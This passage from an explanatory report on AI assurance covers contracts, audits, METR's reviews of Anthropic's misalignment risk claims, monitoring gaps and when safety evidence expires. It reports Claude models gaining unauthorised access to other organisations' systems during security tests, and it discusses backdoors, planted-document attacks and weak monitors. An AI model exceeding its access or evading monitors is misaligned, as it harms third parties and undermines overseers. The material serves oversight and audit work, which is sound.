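Contracts are also useful where the law is unclear. In early 2025, A&O Shearman considered it uncertain how much fine-tuning would make a company the "provider" of a general-purpose model under the AI Act. A contract can specify who must produce a test report whether or not the company counts as a provider, although it cannot remove legal duties.

The main weakness of a contract clause is that another party has to agree to it. The developer of a free open-weight model has signed no contract with the company, and a large cloud provider may refuse to change its standard terms for a small customer. The company could rent a model from a host that does promise evidence, but it would then pay every month for a model it could have downloaded for free.

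*Separate questionnaires* for developers and deployers, which Nathanson and colleagues recommended after their OPAL pilot, take much less work. The insurer in the earlier example could ask the base model's developer about the web data and the support company about the tickets. If one company answered "unknown", the other's "yes" would not hide it. But somebody has to compare the two forms, and a question can be missing from both. The developer might truthfully report tests of the original weights, and the deployer its access controls, while neither form covers the quantized copy.

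A second form also makes it easier for model developers to pass work to application developers. *Measuring What Matters* warns that testing by application developers could inadvertently shift the burden away from model developers, although such tests are meant to complement the model developers' own. The support company can test whether its assistant leaks tickets, but its staff of three cannot repeat the developer's work on the base model.

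A single accountable owner is the best remedy for failures inside the company. This person would go through the stage-by-stage table, ask for each missing record and refuse to launch without it. Security Today (2026) describes a survey of 113 CISOs in which 74% of the optimistic respondents reported clearly defined ownership of AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimistic ones. This offers some support for having a single owner, but the survey result concerns optimism rather than security, and well-run companies may simply have both clear ownership and optimistic CISOs.

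The owner's role takes up a substantial part of someone's working week, and the owner can become a bottleneck if every small change needs their approval. The role also fails if the owner takes the blame for problems without having the authority to act. In the same survey, 81% of the optimists controlled the AI security budget, compared with half of the pessimists. The owner at the support company would need at least a budget for testers, access to the document store's settings and the right to postpone a launch. Even then, the owner could not make the base model's developer reveal anything.

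A committee spreads the work and brings in people who know about things like the Friday uploads. But six people who meet for an hour a week use 312 working hours a year, and each member may assume that another is following up. A committee would work better as a source of information for the owner than as the owner's replacement.

A company of this size would probably do best to appoint the owner first, then negotiate clauses with the payment supplier and the cloud host, and use questionnaires for everyone else. It can also test the arrangement, as ISACA's question suggests, by having someone phone the owner one evening, report a run of strange refunds, and time how long the payment software takes to stop accepting requests from the assistant.

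## Who checks the evidence, and how long does it stay valid?

The owner who approves the assistant's launch has a reason to read the evidence generously, because a harsh reading would delay the launch. Someone with less at stake can check the evidence again, but only as far as the company gives them access. Their conclusion also describes the assistant at one point in time, and it may stop being valid as the company keeps changing the assistant.

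### Four kinds of check

In a *self-assessment*, a company judges its own system. In a *customer review*, a buyer asks for records, and perhaps a trial account, before signing a contract. In an *independent audit*, an outsider with no stake in the result checks the system against stated criteria. In *certification*, an authorised body issues a certificate that a product or organisation meets a standard, usually after an audit. Other people rely on the certificate without seeing the evidence.

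| Check | Access it usually needs | What it can establish about the assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Documents, weights, staff and logs, all of which the company already has | Potentially something about every threat | The assessor may want the launch to go ahead |
| Customer review | Documents, and sometimes a way to send the model queries | Whether the records agree with each other, and whether simple attacks through the chat window work | The company chooses what to show |
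| Independent audit | Documents, staff interviews, logs and queries; also the weights and tickets for T2 | Whether the evidence supports the claims | The company can limit access, and often pays the auditor |
| Certification | Whatever the standard requires, often documents, interviews and a sample of records | That the company met the listed requirements on a given date | The list may omit the main threat |

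An auditor who can only query the model might learn something about T4 by spending a week trying to extract customer data. But they could not compare the tuned weights with a clean model's, or find out about the Friday uploads, because that requires talking to the support office.

Even specialist evaluators often have limited access. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic, the developer, provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also query the model for 10 business days and see its reasoning, but ran only a few tests, to complement what Anthropic had supplied. Anthropic could then edit the summary, which METR approved. An assessment like this is more independent than a system card, but most of the evidence in this one came from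 the developer.

### A framework for outside assessors

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes how an outsider might examine a whole system. It distinguishes assurance from auditing more sharply than most people do. In its terms, an audit looks mainly at a system's results, usually after deployment, and identifies compliance failures. Assurance also covers the process that produced the results, continues through the lifecycle, and is meant to help the team improve.

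The framework has five design requirements. An assessment should cover both process and results, include every stage and everyone involved, give the assessor clear instructions, produce concrete recommendations, and have evidence that it works. The prototype consists of the responsibility matrix, interview questions for each role, a rubric and a template for the final report. The rubric grades each topic from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process and once for the outcome. The support company might have a careful procedure for screening tickets and still get a low grade for outcome, because the tuned model contains a backdoor.

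The lowest of the four overall ratings is "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This is useful because a company that refuses to show its logs can't advertise a clean result. However, the rubric weights all its topics equally, so a weakness that lets strangers issue refunds could count no more than a poorly planned workflow.

The researchers tried the framework on two real systems. They interviewed four employees of a large firm about a tool for tagging business documents, and seven people about a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They also showed six experts a 10-minute presentation and asked whether the framework looked sound and usable. The responses were encouraging, but the researchers applied their own framework, and the firm had already shut down the tagging tool. The study therefore could not show that an assessment improves a system. The researchers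 acknowledge that showing this would take a randomised study over several years, and they cite a finding that about two thirds of tools for responsible AI come with no evidence of usability or effectiveness.

The supply of assessors is another problem. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, but independent assessors were a relatively small part of it. The roadmap listed four obstacles: buyers can't easily judge an assessor's quality, too few people have the skills, companies hesitate to share information, and assessors need better tools. The government planned an £11 million innovation fund, a consortium to develop professional standards, and work on skills and access to information. Money for tools is probably the easiest part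 to deliver, but the support company's auditor would still need someone to grant access to the document store.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models, as they stood in mid-July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with eight numbered claims, which amount to the following argument:

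- The models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
- The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic has not found is very unlikely to be pervasive. If it appears only in certain contexts, the expected harm is low.
- Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, and "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the pervasive kind.
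- The list of threats is sufficient, and the risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion in response to Anthropic's comments.

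Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

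METR reached the same verdict as Anthropic, but how long they continue to agree depends on the reasons each had for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe requires a model able to cause one (1% likely), a harmful aim in that model (10%) and safeguards that fail to stop it (20%). The developer multiplies these to estimate a risk of 0.02%. A reviewer who accepts only the first figure can conclude only that the risk is at most 1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and the other figures stay the same, the developer's estimate rises to 1%, but the reviewer's upper bound rises to 50%.

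Someone working through a checklist of controls could have ticked "monitoring in place" and "alignment assessment completed" without learning any of this. Someone reviewing an argument has to ask whether each piece of evidence supports the claim it is meant to support, and what would remain of the argument without it. Most of METR's criticisms are undercutting challenges, which weaken the support for the conclusion without showing that it is false.

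A review published in May is a simpler example. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from research automation by Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model. Part of its evidence was an internal survey on how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An entry such as "staff surveyed: yes" would have been true without revealing any of these flaws. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

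### Can the checker be checked?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. In response, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with similar connections would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

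METR's published criticism suggests that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. However, a reviewer who finds a report inadequate still has no authority to stop a release. A right of veto can also influence a review without being used, because the reviewers know about it while they write.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, suggests a partial remedy, which is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence and method as possible. Outside scientists could then form their own views and notice which evaluators are too friendly. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, also doubts that companies' safety claims are precise enough to verify. She would rather have investigators generate new evidence about a risk than check a company's structured argument. This seems right for misalignment, where there is no settled way to measure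 the danger, but the support company's claim about refunds above €200 is already precise enough to check.

Wider access can make publication harder. METR's October reviewers had only a report to read, and Anthropic redacted nothing. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared extensive private data. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore had to take more on trust, although METR negotiated the right to say when its findings depended significantly on redacted material. The support company could offer its customers the same arrangement if an auditor's report contained working attacks.

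The access was still worthwhile. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk in July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The coming duty to hire an auditor

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no such requirement. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models (the most advanced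 ones) and no financial conflicts. Within 30 days, developers must post a summary and a redacted report and send both to the state.

The auditor must judge whether the developer substantially complies with the law and assess its internal controls. A developer might pass by faithfully following a framework that contains a poor argument. However, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as examining the risks of models and the measures against them, so auditors may interpret the task more broadly. Their work must also be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a demanding requirement in a field with few accepted standards. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary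 expertise. The law does not cover the support company, but the company might still benefit if more people learn to audit AI.

### When does evidence expire?

Evidence expires when a change makes it a poor guide to the current system. Five kinds of change matter most:

- *New weights.* Any measurement of the model's behaviour describes the old version.
- *New tools.* The same behaviour can now have worse consequences.
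- *New data.* Recent tickets may contain poison or personal details that nobody has looked for, and new files in the store may contain instructions.
- *A new attack.* Earlier failures to break the system say less about what an attacker can do now.
- *A changed threat model.* The company learns of a new kind of attacker, or finds that an assumption was false.

A log from March remains an accurate record of 300 attacks on the March model, but it no longer supports conclusions about the current assistant. The tester can repeat those attacks on the new model.

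Suppose in June the support company fine-tunes its model again on six months of new tickets and gives the assistant a tool for changing delivery addresses. The base model and the payment software stay the same.

| Artefact | After the update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hash log for the base model's files (T1) | Survives | The files have not changed |
| Source records for the tickets (T2) | Survive in part | The new tickets need records of their own |
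| Search for backdoors (T2) | Expires | It examined the old weights |
| Code review and tests of the refund limits (T3) | Survive | The payment software has the same hash and settings |
| Tests with planted documents (T3) | Expire | The model is new, and a document could now redirect a parcel |
| Attempts to extract customer data (T4) | Expire | The model has seen new personal data, and the tool may reveal addresses |
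| Access settings and trial theft (T5) | Survive in part | They cover the old storage, but training may have left a copy elsewhere |
| Bill of materials | Expires | It lists the old weights and omits the tool |
| Threat model and the manager's acceptance of risk | Expire | Neither considered stolen parcels |

Only two of the nine items remain fully valid, and the reviewer should confirm that the new tool cannot move money before relying on the second. The manager's acceptance is the easiest to overlook. It was based on a maximum loss of €1,500 a day in refunds. An attacker who redirects ten parcels worth €300 each would cost the company €3,000, and no refund would appear in the accounts.

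The update would have been easier to check if the company had made the two changes separately. If it had only fine-tuned the model, it could have kept the same threat model. If it had only added the tool, the weights would not have changed, so the results of the backdoor search would still have applied to them, although a hidden trigger could have done more harm.

When the weights or the software change, the company can use the hashes in the release index to find expired records automatically. This check doesn't detect newly published attacks, so the company has to assign a person to read about them and compare them with the threat model. That person can rule out an attack on image classifiers in a minute, but an attack that uses hidden text in PDF files calls for a new test the same week, because customers attach PDFs to their complaints.

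### Fixed dates or continuous monitoring?

A yearly review is predictable, so people can set aside time to question the whole argument. But if the company fine-tunes the model every month, a yearly test covers one version in twelve. A change made on a random day, such as opening the document store to suppliers, would go unreviewed for six months on average. A program that compares the store's user list with the previous day's would find that change within a day.

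Outside reviews of fast-moving developers face the same delay. Anthropic's report described its models as of 15 July, and METR published its misalignment review on 20 October, 97 days later. Stating the date at least shows readers how old the evidence is. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four developers, dates its findings to the period from 16 February to 16 March.

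Continuous monitoring can fail without anyone noticing. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (programs that sort content as harmful or harmless). As a result, it had to downgrade an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. Monitors therefore need testing too. The support company could add a fake user to the document store every week and check whether the alarm goes off.

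Known incidents can serve the same purpose. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered them while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reading the 9.2 million flagged in the first. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

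Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A scan with a 47% chance of catching each incident would catch all four about 5% of the time. All four also occurred in tests built by the same partner, so they are weak evidence of whether the scan would recognise a different kind of incident.

The support company needs both methods. Programs can monitor the hashes, permissions and refund totals every day, and each significant change should trigger the tests that depend on it. Once a year, someone who did not build the assistant should reread the assumptions, because the automated checks will not detect a false one.

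### Does checking reduce successful attacks?

There seems to be almost no evidence either way for AI systems. The closest evidence comes from older schemes such as Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for five basic security controls, including firewalls and prompt software updates. At the basic level, a company completes a self-assessment, which a certification body reviews. The "Plus" level adds technical tests by an assessor. Certificates last a year. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has advertised that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

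The controls are sensible, but companies that seek a certificate may have been more careful to begin with. Suppose there are 1,000 careful firms, of which 1% make a claim each year, and 1,000 careless ones, of which 10% do. If 80% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones obtain a certificate that has no effect, 2% of certified firms will make a claim, compared with about 8.4% of the rest. The certificate would appear to cut claims by 76%. Selection could therefore explain much of the advertised difference, although the true effect isn't necessarily small.

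Insurance claims also miss some attacks, because some victims have no insurance and others never discover what happened. Better checking can increase the number of recorded incidents. Anthropic's count rose from three to four because it found an incident from January while preparing evidence for an outsider. A regulator who compared only the totals might conclude that a company was more dangerous because it had checked more thoroughly.

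A fairer test would offer free audits to firms chosen at random, then investigate attacks on those firms and on a comparison group with equal care. If attackers succeed against 5% of support assistants a year and an audit halves that rate, researchers would need about 900 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could get an answer sooner by having testers attack every assistant before and after the audits, though this would measure resistance to those testers rather than to real criminals.
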